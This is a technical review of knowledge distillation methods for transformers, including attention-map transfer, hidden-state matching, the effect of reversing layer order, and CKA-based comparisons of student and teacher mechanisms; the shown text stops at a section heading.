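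Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried matching sensitivity maps, which are gradients of the classification loss with respect to each input pixel. These maps measure the effect of small input changes on the loss but not the steps in between, so two networks can have the same sensitivities and different internal steps. Matching the teacher's sensitivities lowered a student's error from 13.5% to 12.1%. Training the student without a teacher to have mirror-image sensitivities for mirrored images lowered it to 11.8%. These were single runs, but they suggest that much of the gain comes from smoother training.

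### Which token takes from which

Each attention head in a transformer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these vectors, and $d$ is the width of a query, the head computes

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and each row of $A$ sums to 1. The layer then multiplies the output $O$ by another matrix and adds the result to the tokens' hidden states, which the MLP and later layers process.

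There is a good argument that matching $A$ brings a student closer to its teacher's mechanism than matching hidden states does. Information moves between tokens only through attention. If every head in the student has the teacher's map, information can move only between the same tokens as in the teacher, and with the same weights. Matching $A$ also uses no projector, so the student itself has to produce the match.

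An attention map shows how much weight a head gives each token, but not what information the head takes from it. Suppose a head completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the last token, it gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9 and "John" a weight of 0.1 (ignoring the other words). The teacher's values are (1, 0) for Mary and (0, 1) for John, so the head's output is (0.9, 0.1), and later layers can read the right name from it. The student has the same map, but its value for both names is (1, 0), which encodes only that the word is a name, so its output is (1, 0). Swapping the two weights changes the teacher's output to (0.1, 0.9) but doesn't change the student's, because a weighted average of identical values doesn't depend on the weights. Some heads in DistilGPT-2 likewise have attention patterns similar to those of GPT-2's heads but don't have a matching function.

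Matching attention maps also doesn't determine how the student uses each head's output. A student could reproduce the teacher's maps in spare heads and multiply their outputs by zero, much as it could keep the teacher's features in idle neurons. Nor does matching determine how the student computes the attention weights. For example, adding the same vector to every key changes all of a token's scores by the same amount, so the weights after softmax stay the same.

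But different attention maps can produce the same output. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a layer that averages over an image. One head can average over the whole image, or two heads can each average over one half and contribute half of the result. The layer's output is the same either way, but comparing the heads would show little similarity.

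### What MiniLM adds

TinyBERT matches attention layer by layer, alongside its hidden-state term. The attention term has the general form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{a} D\big(A^{s}_{l,a},\, A^{t}_{g(l),a}\big)$$

where $l$ runs over the student's layers and $a$ over the heads, $D$ measures the difference between two maps, and $g$ assigns teacher layers to student layers at even intervals. It constrains the routes at many depths but doesn't constrain the values.

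Wang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *MiniLM*, used only the last layer of each network and added a term for the values. With $H$ heads and $n$ tokens, their two terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = \frac{1}{Hn}\sum_{a=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(A^{t}_{a,i}\,\|\,A^{s}_{a,i}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{VR}} = \frac{1}{Hn}\sum_{a=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(R^{t}_{a,i}\,\|\,R^{s}_{a,i}\big)$$

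$$R_a = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{V_aV_a^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $A_{a,i}$ and $R_{a,i}$ are the rows for token $i$ in head $a$. $R$ is the value relation, which measures how similar the tokens' values are to one another. Each head's $R$ has one row and one column per token, so the student's values can have a different width from the teacher's.

In the example of Mary and John, the teacher's values for the two names are perpendicular, and the first row of its value relation is about (0.67, 0.33). The student's values are the same for both names, so its row is (0.5, 0.5), and the value-relation loss penalizes a difference that the attention term does not.

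The two terms together also fix something that neither fixes alone. If $a_i$ is the row of $A$ for token $i$, and $o_i$ is the head's output there, then

$$\|o_i - o_j\|^2 = (a_i - a_j)^{\top}\, VV^{\top}\, (a_i - a_j)$$

If both losses are zero on a sentence, the student's attention rows $a_i$ equal the teacher's. Its inner products $VV^{\top}$ also match the teacher's, up to a factor set by the widths of the heads and a constant added to every entry. The constant drops out of the distance formula because the entries of $a_i - a_j$ sum to zero. The value term therefore makes the student match the relative distances between the head's outputs at different tokens, as well as the attention weights.

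This loss is relational, so it allows rotations. It compares tokens only with others in the same sentence, so the student can use different rotations for two sentences without penalty, which a comparison across a mixed batch would not allow. No fixed weights in the later layers could then decode the name "Mary" in both sentences. Training probably doesn't produce such a student.

The loss also doesn't depend on anything after the last layer's attention, so that layer's MLP learns nothing from the teacher. The student learns how to use the head's outputs only during later fine-tuning on a particular task, which doesn't involve the teacher.

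Over eight language tasks, BERT averaged 81.5, and its six-layer students averaged 80.4 for MiniLM, 79.1 for TinyBERT and 75.2 for DistilBERT. The three students also differ in other parts of their training, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the value term. But MiniLM's score does show that a student can come close to its teacher's accuracy without layer-by-layer matching.

A second version, *MiniLMv2* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2020), matches only relations between query, key and value vectors, and no longer requires the student to have as many heads as the teacher. When the numbers differ, the student's heads cannot be paired one-to-one with the teacher's, which removes the last such correspondence between the two models.

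### Learning from attention alone

The best evidence that attention maps matter comes from vision transformers. Li and colleagues wanted to know why pretraining helps. Their teacher was a large vision transformer that had learned to fill in missing patches of images. The student was the same size, started with random weights, and had to classify ImageNet photographs, a different task from the teacher's.

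In one method, attention copy, the student uses the teacher's attention weights in every head, so the teacher runs alongside it even after training. The student learns everything else from the labels. In the other method, attention distillation, the student computes its own attention maps, and a loss penalizes differences from the teacher's maps in the first 18 of 24 layers.

| Method | Accuracy |
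|---|---|
| Maps copied from an untrained network | 72.7% |
| Student trained from scratch | 83.0% |
| Maps copied from the pretrained teacher | 85.1% |
| Maps copied from the fine-tuned teacher | 85.6% |
| Maps distilled from the pretrained teacher | 85.7% |
| Teacher with all its weights fine-tuned | 85.7% |

The maps alone therefore provide the whole benefit of pretraining on this test. They have to be specific to each image, since using the same average map for every image gave only 79.7%. Matching the teacher's hidden features instead gave 81.3%. Li and colleagues list 83.0% for training from scratch in their main results but 79.7% alongside the feature-matching result, so it is unclear whether feature matching helped at all. Features learned for filling in patches may not suit classification well.

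In attention copy, the teacher computes the student's attention maps, so if sharing maps led to shared features, it should do so here. Li and colleagues compared the students' features with those of the fine-tuned network, which does the same task, and found low similarity (CKA), roughly the same as for a network trained from scratch. They also averaged the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned network and reached 86.3% accuracy. Averaging helps only if the two networks make different mistakes, but two networks trained in the same way usually differ somewhat too.

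The low CKA and the different mistakes suggest that the student learned to send information along the same routes as the teacher but learned on its own what to send. If so, the two partly share a mechanism. The effect of matching was also limited to the layers that the loss covered. In one example that Li and colleagues plotted, the attention map in the last layer, which the loss didn't cover, looked like that of a network trained from scratch.

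Matching attention maps doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on unfamiliar images. The distilled student and the fine-tuned network were equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the student was less accurate on drawings and other renditions (56.8% against 59.6%) and on photographs chosen for their difficulty (54.3% against 56.5%).

### When the maps stay the same and the behaviour changes

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, repeated the comparison with a smaller network and 100 classes, and measured the average divergence from the teacher's maps. The student's copy was nearly perfect by this measure, with a divergence of 0.017. The divergence was 1.65 for a network that started with the teacher's weights, which training could change, and 2.15 for a student trained from scratch.

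To measure robustness, Ponnock divided accuracy on unfamiliar images by accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes. Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy levels off, halted one student after 145 epochs (passes through the training data), with a ratio of 0.437 compared with the fine-tuned network's 0.494. When Ponnock let the same student train for all 300 epochs, its ratio rose to 0.490 and its accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5%. Yet the degree to which different tokens attended to the same places had barely changed since epoch 24, so this feature of the student's attention maps cannot explain the improvement.

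With full training, the gap in robustness almost vanished for two of three students and shrank to 0.011 for the third. The weakness that Li and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to training time, though their network was 14 times larger and had already caught up in ordinary accuracy. A gap remained on artificially corrupted images, where the fully trained students scored about 0.71, compared with 0.75 for a fine-tuned network and 0.72 for one trained from scratch. Those last two scores each come from a single run.

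Ponnock also intervened on the maps by adding a training penalty that made tokens differ more in where they attend. The penalty shifted this property by half the difference between distilled and fine-tuned networks, but robustness did not change consistently. With three runs per setting, the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points. Ponnock infers that the weakness lies in the features, which fits the results, but he reached this by ruling out one alternative rather than by measuring the features.

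### Maps that the student cannot use

The benefit of attention transfer depends on the teacher, which suggests that a student can't use just any good map. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 families on a standard student. Seven families helped the student, including every family they retested from the earlier study. The other four left it worse than a student trained from scratch. Attention distillation from a small DINOv2 teacher gave 61.7% after 20 epochs, compared with 63.1% for training from scratch and 75.6% for a small DeiT teacher. Copying the teacher's attention weights into the student and freezing them also did worse than training from scratch for the same four families, by up to 5.1 percentage points.

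The failing teachers all have parts that the standard student lacks. DINOv2 rescales the output of each block, CLIP has an extra normalisation step, and BEiTv2 adds a learned amount to each attention score according to the distance between two patches. When Qin and colleagues gave the student the same parts, randomly initialised, attention transfer helped in all four cases. The parts alone lowered the accuracy of students trained from scratch by 2.3 to 3.0 points, so the gain did not come from a better architecture.

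Qin and colleagues conclude that the maps are useful only inside a matching architecture. But the failing students copied only the early maps almost perfectly. They diverged sharply from the teacher in the last three layers, and the added parts removed this divergence. A simpler possible explanation is therefore that these students never learned the right maps, rather than that they had them and couldn't use them. Either way, a loss on attention maps does not by itself make a student process images as its teacher does.

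In one test in *CompoDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) put a teacher's attention maps directly into an already trained student. Both were multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. The student had about two billion parameters and had learned mainly from the teacher's outputs. It was good at naming objects but poor at compositional reasoning, such as telling who is doing what to whom. On compositional questions, its attention over the image was no closer to the teacher's than that of a student trained without distillation.

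During testing, Kim and colleagues replaced the student's attention maps over the image with the average of its own and the teacher's, and its answers improved slightly. When they used only the teacher's maps, its answers became slightly worse. If the student's later steps had used attention as the teacher's do, the teacher's maps should have helped at least as much as the average. Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between the teacher's maps and the student's features. But the student had also only ever worked with its own maps, so any sudden replacement might have disturbed it.

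The researchers then trained a student with an attention loss on the middle layers. To reduce the mismatch, they also gave it the teacher's adapter, which translates image features into the language model's input. The attention loss raised average accuracy on compositional reasoning from 63.8% to 66.7%, compared with 70.3% for the teacher. So the student could benefit from the teacher's maps once it had learned to work with them, but the gain does not show whether it uses them for the same steps as the teacher.

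### A component that training bypassed

A student may also satisfy an attention loss with one part of its machinery and leave the intended part unused. This happened in attempts to make language models cheaper to run on long texts. In ordinary attention, the work grows with the square of the length of the text, because every token needs a weight for every earlier one. Linear attention avoids this by replacing the exponential in the softmax with a product $\phi(q)^{\top}\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a learned function. The output at token $t$ becomes

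$$o_t = \frac{\phi(q_t)^{\top}\sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)v_i^{\top}}{\phi(q_t)^{\top}\sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)}$$

and the network can keep the two sums as running totals.

LoLCATs converts an existing model, the teacher, into a student that combines two kinds of attention in each layer. Ordinary attention handles a window of recent tokens, and linear attention handles everything before it. LoLCATs first trains the student to match the combined output to that of the teacher's full attention, then fine-tunes the student on text.

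Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, switched off each part in turn. They tested two models they had converted themselves with a 64-token window, and one released by the method's developers. The table gives average scores on six standard benchmarks.

| Attention in use | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, released |
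|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| None | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

Two of the three models do slightly better without linear attention. With only linear attention, all three do about as badly as with no attention at all. On single benchmarks, removing linear attention could change a score by several points in either direction. Llama 3 fell from 71.6 to 65.1 on one, while the released model fell from 58.9 to 55.6 on another and rose from 70.1 to 74.1 on a third. Many of the questions are short, so they contain few distant tokens for linear attention to handle. Even so, anyone who judged the conversion by its overall score would have credited linear attention for performance that came from the window.

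Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the failure to the matching loss. They trained the linear part of Mistral-7B with different losses, skipped the fine-tuning and tested it alone. It scored 35.41 after training on the combined output, 47.23 when its own output had to match the teacher's, and 46.94 when its attention weights had to match. Like a loss with a flexible projector, a loss on the combined output doesn't determine which part does the matching. The result counts against matching the sum of several components and is mild evidence for matching attention maps, since the part trained on them at least learned to work by itself.

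They also found ways to prevent the bypass. One is to switch the window off at random during fine-tuning, 90% of the time at first and half the time later. Models trained this way scored well below their full performance when they had only the window, so they had come to depend on linear attention.

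## Hidden-state matching in BERT-style students, and whether layer order matters

BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Its standard version has 12 layers, while its students often have three to six. Matching hidden states at several depths therefore requires a layer map, which assigns a teacher layer to each student layer. Layer maps normally keep the teacher's order, which makes sense if the student is meant to go through the same stages as the teacher. One can test whether the order matters by training a student on a reversed map.

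### DistilBERT's copied layers

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, halved the number of layers but kept their width. They combined output distillation and ordinary prediction of missing words with a cosine loss, which turns the student's hidden states towards the teacher's. Over $n$ tokens, the cosine loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_s(i),\, h_t(i)\big)\Big)$$

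The paper doesn't specify which layers' hidden states this loss compares, but the training code released by Hugging Face (2019) does. The loss compares only the last layer of each network, at every token except padding, and needs no projector because the two widths are equal. No part of DistilBERT's training loss compares its other five layers with BERT's.

Any resemblance between those layers probably comes from the starting weights. The student starts with pieces of the teacher's mechanism, because its word embeddings, output weights and six layers are copied from BERT (the layers are BERT's 1st, 3rd, 5th, 8th, 10th and 12th). But none of these layers were adjacent in BERT, so each one after the first receives input from a layer it didn't directly follow before, and training then changes the weights.

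Sanh and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the effect on the average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. BERT scored 79.5, and the student with nothing removed scored 77.0.

| Change to the recipe | Effect on the student's score |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights instead of copied layers | −3.69 |
| No output distillation | −2.96 |
| No cosine loss | −1.46 |
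| No loss for predicting missing words | −0.31 |

Copying the teacher's layers into the student helped more than twice as much as matching hidden states. BERT mechanisms found in DistilBERT therefore can't be attributed to the matching loss without also testing a student that started from random weights.

In October 2019, Hugging Face announced that it had used the same method on GPT-2 to make DistilGPT-2. If that included the cosine loss, DistilGPT-2 was trained to match both the teacher's outputs and its last hidden layer.

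### TinyBERT's fixed map

Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, trained a student with four layers of width 312, compared with BERT's 12 layers of width 768. It has 14.5 million parameters and BERT has 109 million. Because the widths differ, the student cannot start from copied layers, and the losses on hidden states $H$ and word embeddings $E$ need learned matrices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hid}} = \text{MSE}(H_s W_h,\, H_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} = \text{MSE}(E_s W_e,\, E_t)$$

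MSE is the mean squared error. The map is $g(m) = 3m$, so the student's four layers learn from BERT's layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each pair of layers also has a loss on attention scores. This recipe constrains the student at many more depths than DistilBERT's, although the learned matrices still allow its hidden states to use different coordinates from the teacher's.

Training has two stages. In the first, the student matches the original BERT's embeddings, hidden states and attention on English Wikipedia, with no loss on outputs. In the second, it matches the same features of a BERT fine-tuned on a particular task, using 20 altered copies of each training example. For most tasks, this matching takes 20 epochs. Three epochs of output distillation follow, during which nothing keeps the hidden states matched. They might drift apart, as they could in FitNets, but they have less time to do so.

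Jiao and colleagues removed the losses in turn and averaged four development scores, two of them from the same task:

| Student | Average |
|---|---|
| All losses | 75.6 |
| No embedding loss | 74.1 |
| No output distillation | 73.5 |
| No hidden-state loss | 72.9 |
| No attention loss | 71.0 |
| No hidden-state or attention loss | 56.3 |

The drop to 56.3 is weaker evidence for matching than it may look, because it partly measures the lack of any pretraining. Jiao and colleagues explain that without those two losses, nothing trains the student's transformer layers during the first stage, and so this student starts on its task with untrained layers. Removing the whole first stage from the full recipe gave 72.5, removing the task-specific stage gave 68.5, and leaving out the altered examples gave 68.4.

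They also compared layer maps. Students that learned from BERT's bottom four layers averaged 71.3 and those that learned from the top four averaged about 70.9, compared with 75.6 for evenly spaced layers. Most of the gap comes from CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where evenly spaced layers scored 50.8, the bottom four 38.5, and the top four 35.9. Without CoLA, the gap is under two points. All three maps keep the teacher's layer order, so the comparison tests which layers to match but not whether they have to be in order.

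### Turning the map around

Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, tested order directly. Their teachers were 12-layer networks that had already learned a task, and their main students had three layers of the same width. (For generating text, teacher and student had that many layers in both the encoder, which reads the input, and the decoder, which writes the output.) Every student learned from the teacher's outputs, and the matched students also learned from its hidden states, in one of four arrangements:

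- Forward matching assigns evenly spaced teacher layers in their normal order.
- Reverse matching assigns upper teacher layers to lower student layers.
- All-to-one matching gives every student layer the teacher's middle layer as its target.
- Random matching shuffles the forward targets once before training. Its scores are averages over five shuffles.

The table shows results on five of their six tasks. In MNLI-m the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, in QNLI whether a passage answers a question, and in SST-2 whether a review is positive. These three are scored by accuracy, in per cent. DART requires turning structured data into sentences, and the last task is translation from English to Romanian. Both are scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

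| Student | MNLI-m | QNLI | SST-2 | DART | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, no matching | 63.2 | 61.2 | 81.1 | 38.76 | 8.02 |
| Random start, forward | 72.5 | 64.7 | 85.1 | 32.64 | 18.13 |
| Random start, reverse | 69.3 | 65.2 | 83.3 | 33.12 | 17.15 |
| Random start, all-to-one | 74.0 | 65.0 | 85.4 | 33.86 | 17.16 |
| Random start, random order | 71.2 | 64.4 | 82.9 | 32.67 | 16.70 |
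| Copied layers, no matching | 77.4 | 81.2 | 88.7 | 46.32 | 22.36 |
| Copied layers, forward | 79.7 | 83.8 | 92.3 | 47.94 | 22.65 |
| Copied layers, reverse | 79.2 | 83.2 | 89.6 | 48.45 | 21.57 |
| Copied layers, all-to-one | 79.4 | 82.8 | 91.4 | 47.10 | 21.89 |
| Copied layers, random order | 79.3 | 82.6 | 90.7 | 48.18 | 22.04 |
| The teacher itself | 84.5 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 48.80 | 25.90 |

On MNLI-m, forward matching improved a randomly initialised student by 9.3 points and reverse matching by 6.1, about two thirds as much. All-to-one matching, whose targets have no order, gave the best result. For a student initialised with copied layers, forward matching added 2.3 points and reverse matching 1.8.

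Copying layers without any matching raised accuracy by 14.2 points, more than any arrangement of targets did. According to *How to Distill your BERT* (2023), pretrained starting weights matter in this kind of distillation because the student learns from the teacher only briefly while training on the task.

DART is an exception, because every kind of matching there lowered the score of a randomly initialised student by about five to six points. Yu and colleagues suspect that matching made these students overfit. All four arrangements helped students with copied layers on DART. Translation with copied layers is another exception, because only forward matching did better than no matching, and by just 0.29 points.

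Yu and colleagues also trained students with six and nine layers, all starting from copied layers:

| Matching | MNLI-m, six layers | MNLI-m, nine layers | Translation, six layers | Translation, nine layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 84.2 | 24.91 | 25.88 |
| Forward | 83.5 | 84.1 | 25.00 | 25.67 |
| Reverse | 82.1 | 83.2 | 24.30 | 25.11 |
| All-to-one | 82.3 | 83.2 | 24.44 | 25.43 |
| Random order | 82.3 | 84.4 | 24.38 | 25.41 |

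In six-layer students, forward matching added 1.4 points on MNLI-m, while reverse matching gave no benefit. Depth had no consistent effect on how much order mattered. Among students with copied layers, forward matching's lead over reverse matching on MNLI-m was 0.5 points at three layers, 1.4 at six and 0.9 at nine, but on translation it shrank with depth, from 1.08 to 0.70 to 0.56. Forward matching beat reverse matching on both MNLI-m and translation at every depth and with all starting weights. The differences are small, but their consistency suggests that order has some effect. On DART, however, reverse matching did at least as well as forward matching in three of four comparisons.

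The three-layer experiment is also a weak test of order. Reversing three targets swaps the first and last but leaves the middle one in place. Three targets have only six possible orders, so the random shuffles may include the forward or reverse order. With six layers, reversal changes every student layer's target.

### Why the wrong layer can still help

Yu and colleagues explain the similar scores by the angle between two teacher layers as seen from the student. Let $s$ be a student's hidden state, and let $t_i$ and $t_j$ be the hidden states of two teacher layers on the same input. The cosine of this angle is

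$$\cos\theta = \frac{(t_i - s)\cdot(t_j - s)}{\|t_i - s\|\;\|t_j - s\|}$$

Matching layer $i$ pulls $s$ in the direction $t_i - s$. If $s$ moves a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way, its squared distance to the other layer changes by about

$$-2\varepsilon\,(t_i - s)\cdot(t_j - s)$$

When the directions from the student's hidden state to two teacher layers form an acute angle, a step towards one layer is also a step towards the other. Yu and colleagues measured these angles on MNLI and translation and found that they were mostly acute, with both random and copied starting weights.

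The architecture makes this plausible. Each transformer layer adds its result to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it, so even distant layers can have a lot in common. For example, suppose a lower teacher layer holds (10, 1, 0) and an upper one holds (10, 0, 1). A student at (0, 0, 0) would move in nearly the same direction to reach either one, since the cosine between them is $100/101 \approx 0.99$. If the student matches the wrong layer exactly, its squared error against the right layer is 2, or about 2% of that layer's squared length. The student has then learned nearly everything the layers share, but nothing of what distinguishes them.

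However, acute angles alone are weak evidence that the teacher's layers are similar. If $s$, $t_i$ and $t_j$ have equal length and are all perpendicular, their endpoints form an equilateral triangle, so the cosine is 0.5 even though the layers are unrelated. Supporting the explanation would require comparing the measured cosines with those of unrelated vectors of the same lengths. The explanation also covers only why different orders score alike, not why matching did harm on DART.

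A loss on the changes between layers would be more sensitive to order. *MTA* (2026) describes one such method, Feature Dynamics Distillation, which matches both the features along the network's depth and how they change from layer to layer. Subtracting one layer's features from the next layer's removes what they share. In the example, the change from the lower layer to the upper one is (0, −1, 1), and a student that goes through the two stages in reverse has the opposite change, (0, 1, −1).

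### What the reversed students compute

Matching a student's layers to the teacher's in reverse order can bring much of the accuracy gain of forward matching, and repeating a single target across the student's layers can bring more. The gain from forward matching is therefore no evidence that the student follows the teacher's order of computation.

The experiment also doesn't show that forward students fail to follow that order. Yu and colleagues compared task scores and measured angles, but they didn't test what the students' layers do. Two students could reach the same accuracy with the same amount of training, one by learning the teacher's stages and the other by benefiting from features that all the teacher's layers share.

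The reversed students may have met their targets. The teacher needs many layers to compute its late features, so a student that produced them in its first layer would have to compute them in fewer steps, and would clearly match the teacher's features without sharing its mechanism. Alternatively, the students may have largely missed their targets and computed in the usual order, benefiting only from what the layers have in common. This seems more likely for students with copied layers, because they start with the teacher's layers in their normal order.

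CKA similarity scores could help decide between these possibilities if they were calculated on held-out sentences between every student layer and every teacher layer, for forward, reversed and unmatched students. If a reversed student met its targets, its first layer should resemble the teacher's upper layers more than its lower ones. CKA can be sensitive enough to depth for this. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared DistilGPT-2 with GPT-2, the student's last layer scored 0.790 with the teacher layer at the same relative depth, but only 0.314 with the layer of the same number, which is halfway up the teacher.

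A few very large activations can dominate CKA scores. *Latent-MOPD* (2026), which compares a student with six possible teachers, therefore repeats its CKA measurements after zeroing the 1% of dimensions with the largest average activations. It also points out that CKA alone does not determine which layers are best to match.

Showing what the layers do requires interventions. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger et al., 2021) used interchange interventions to train students, but researchers can also use them to examine students after training. For example, they could take two MNLI examples that differ in one word, such as "Some dogs are asleep" and "All dogs are asleep", each paired with the same hypothesis. They would run a network on the first example but, at one layer, replace the hidden state of "some" with that of "all" from the second. They would then measure how far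 the answer moves towards the answer for the second example.

BERT's classifier reads only the hidden state of a marker at the start of the text. The replacement therefore has no effect at the last layer, and it has less effect at any layer after the information about the word has moved to other tokens. Repeating the test at every layer shows at what depth the network moves that information. If forward students move it at the same relative depth as the teacher, while reversed and unmatched students do not, forward matching has transferred some of the teacher's order. If all the students move it at the same relative depth, the order of the targets made no difference to this part of the computation. The six-layer students would be the best subjects, because three layers give too few points for comparison. Six layers is also where forward matching had its largest lead on MNLI-m among students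 with copied layers.

### Hidden-state matching in newer language models

Unlike BERT, most current language models generate text one token at a time, and hidden-state matching has had mixed results with them. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained students of 123 million and 735 million parameters from random weights, using a teacher of 3.4 billion parameters. They matched only the middle layer of each network, because storing the teacher's full hidden states for every token at many layers would take too much space. They gave all methods the same amount of computation.

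Matching hidden states and outputs together did about as well as output distillation alone. Matching hidden states first and then switching to output distillation, as FitNets did, consistently gave slightly lower perplexity than output distillation alone under the same training settings. Lower perplexity means the model is less uncertain about the next token. Scores on other language tasks were no better overall. Since the small benefit came from the method that stops matching partway through training, the results suggest that matching helps by giving the student a good start.

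Students with copied layers gained more from hidden-state matching in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026). The teacher was Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and the students started with copies of 9, 18 or 24 of them at their original width. Adding a loss on hidden states to output distillation improved results by 2–3% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. These students differed from those of Guigon and colleagues in starting weights, width and training task, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

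*DistillLens* (2026) matches layers in the teacher's order at evenly spaced depths, which is meant to stop the student from skipping important steps in the teacher's reasoning. It uses each network's own output weights to convert hidden states into next-token probabilities, then matches those probabilities. Yu and colleagues' results show why crediting an improvement to the teacher's reasoning steps would require a control that matches the layers in reverse order.

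The loss on hidden states can also fall while the model remains useless. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) trained students of Qwen3-1.7B by matching hidden states directly, without reconstructing the teacher's outputs from them. The matching loss fell, but perplexity was 83,248, compared with 18.3 to 18.6 for two methods that used output probabilities. Ordinary recipes avoid this failure by including an output loss, so the result doesn't count against them, but it shows how little the matching loss constrains the student by itself.

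*OPMD* (2026) reports a related problem with the second step, using the features as the teacher does. It maps a teacher's hidden states into the student's space and inserts them during the student's computation. The results suggest that reproducing the teacher's hidden states with a small error doesn't ensure that the student's later layers can use them. To address this, the paper feeds the teacher's states into a frozen copy of the student through a learned connection, then trains the student to match the copy's resulting hidden states. These targets are in a form that the student's later layers can use.

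Conversely, close outputs don't ensure similar hidden states, even when both networks start from the same weights. *OWLET* (2026) trained a video language model to match the outputs of a fixed copy of itself. The divergence between outputs fell to 0.046, but hidden-state similarity, measured by CKA, averaged only 0.614 across layers. But the two networks received different versions of the input, which may explain part of the difference in their hidden states.

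### From matching scores to sharing weights

Some newer methods use CKA as the matching loss. *Improving Language Model Distillation through Hidden State Matching* (Dasgupta and Cohn, 2025) does this so that student and teacher can have different widths without a learned projector. Guigon and colleagues class CKA matching as a fixed technique that ignores certain transformations of the features. A CKA loss prevents a projector from doing part of the matching, but it has CKA's bias towards high-variance directions.

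A weighting scheme in *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) may reduce that bias. The paper trains a version of a language model that stores numbers in only four bits, and adds a loss on the CKA between corresponding layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \text{sg}\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{CKA}} + \epsilon}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{CKA}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CKA}}$ is the average of $1 - \text{CKA}$ over the chosen layers, and sg means training treats the ratio as a constant. As CKA approaches 1, the ratio grows, so a change matters in proportion to the share of the remaining mismatch it removes. In the earlier example of two layers that share one large direction but none of their ten small ones, matching a small direction raises CKA by only 0.0001, but that is a tenth of the remaining mismatch. Small directions therefore count for more late in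 training, unless the output loss has also become very small.

Low-rank cloning goes further and builds the correspondence into the student's weights. In *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the student as many layers as the teacher but narrower hidden states. Training learns a matrix $P$ for each of the teacher's weight matrices $W_t$, and most of the student's weights are then computed as $W_s = W_tP$. A further loss matches the activations inside each layer, including queries, keys, values and the neurons of the MLP.

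For the MLP, this has an exact consequence. If $a$ is the vector of neuron activations just before the last weight matrix, the teacher's MLP outputs $aW_t$. If the student's neurons have the same activations, its MLP outputs

$$aW_s = aW_tP$$

which is the teacher's output in the student's coordinates. Matching the neurons thus guarantees that this part of the student puts them to the same immediate use, which an ordinary matching loss can't do. It also means that an analyst can pair the student's neurons with the teacher's one by one.

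A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 64.98 on nine benchmarks after training on 20 billion tokens. Qwen3-1.7B, a model of about the same size, averaged 63.17 after training on 36 trillion tokens. The student's token count excludes the tokens used to train its teacher, and benchmark scores don't show how closely the student's mechanisms match the teacher's.

The guarantee applies to a single step and assumes a perfect match, which a narrower student will rarely reach. The next layer processes the result through a different learned matrix, fitted only to activations from training text. An ablation creates other activations, and the student's later layers may respond to those differently from the teacher's. Because the neurons come in pairs, one could check this directly by ablating the same neuron in both networks and comparing the effects on their outputs.

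## Behavioural tests for inherited errors, invariances and shortcuts

If a student shares its teacher's mechanism, it should make the teacher's mistakes and ignore what the teacher ignores, even on inputs unlike those in training. Researchers can test this without looking inside either network. A student that regularly answers differently from its teacher can't be following the same steps. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the student may have reached the same answers in another way, and the two networks may agree only because both are right.

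In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student's accuracy on new inputs from its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the teacher's. Later studies rely on this distinction. Agreement alone is a poor measure of fidelity because two networks with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore also measured how often a teacher agrees with a student of a different teacher.

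They used output distillation, often with students that had the teacher's architecture and so could have matched it perfectly. A small network for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough training examples. On CIFAR-100, a larger network's agreement stayed far lower, partly because training failed to match the teacher even on the training images. Distilled students are therefore imperfect copies even in their outputs, and the later studies test which of the teacher's behaviours they pick up.

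### Images that fool the teacher

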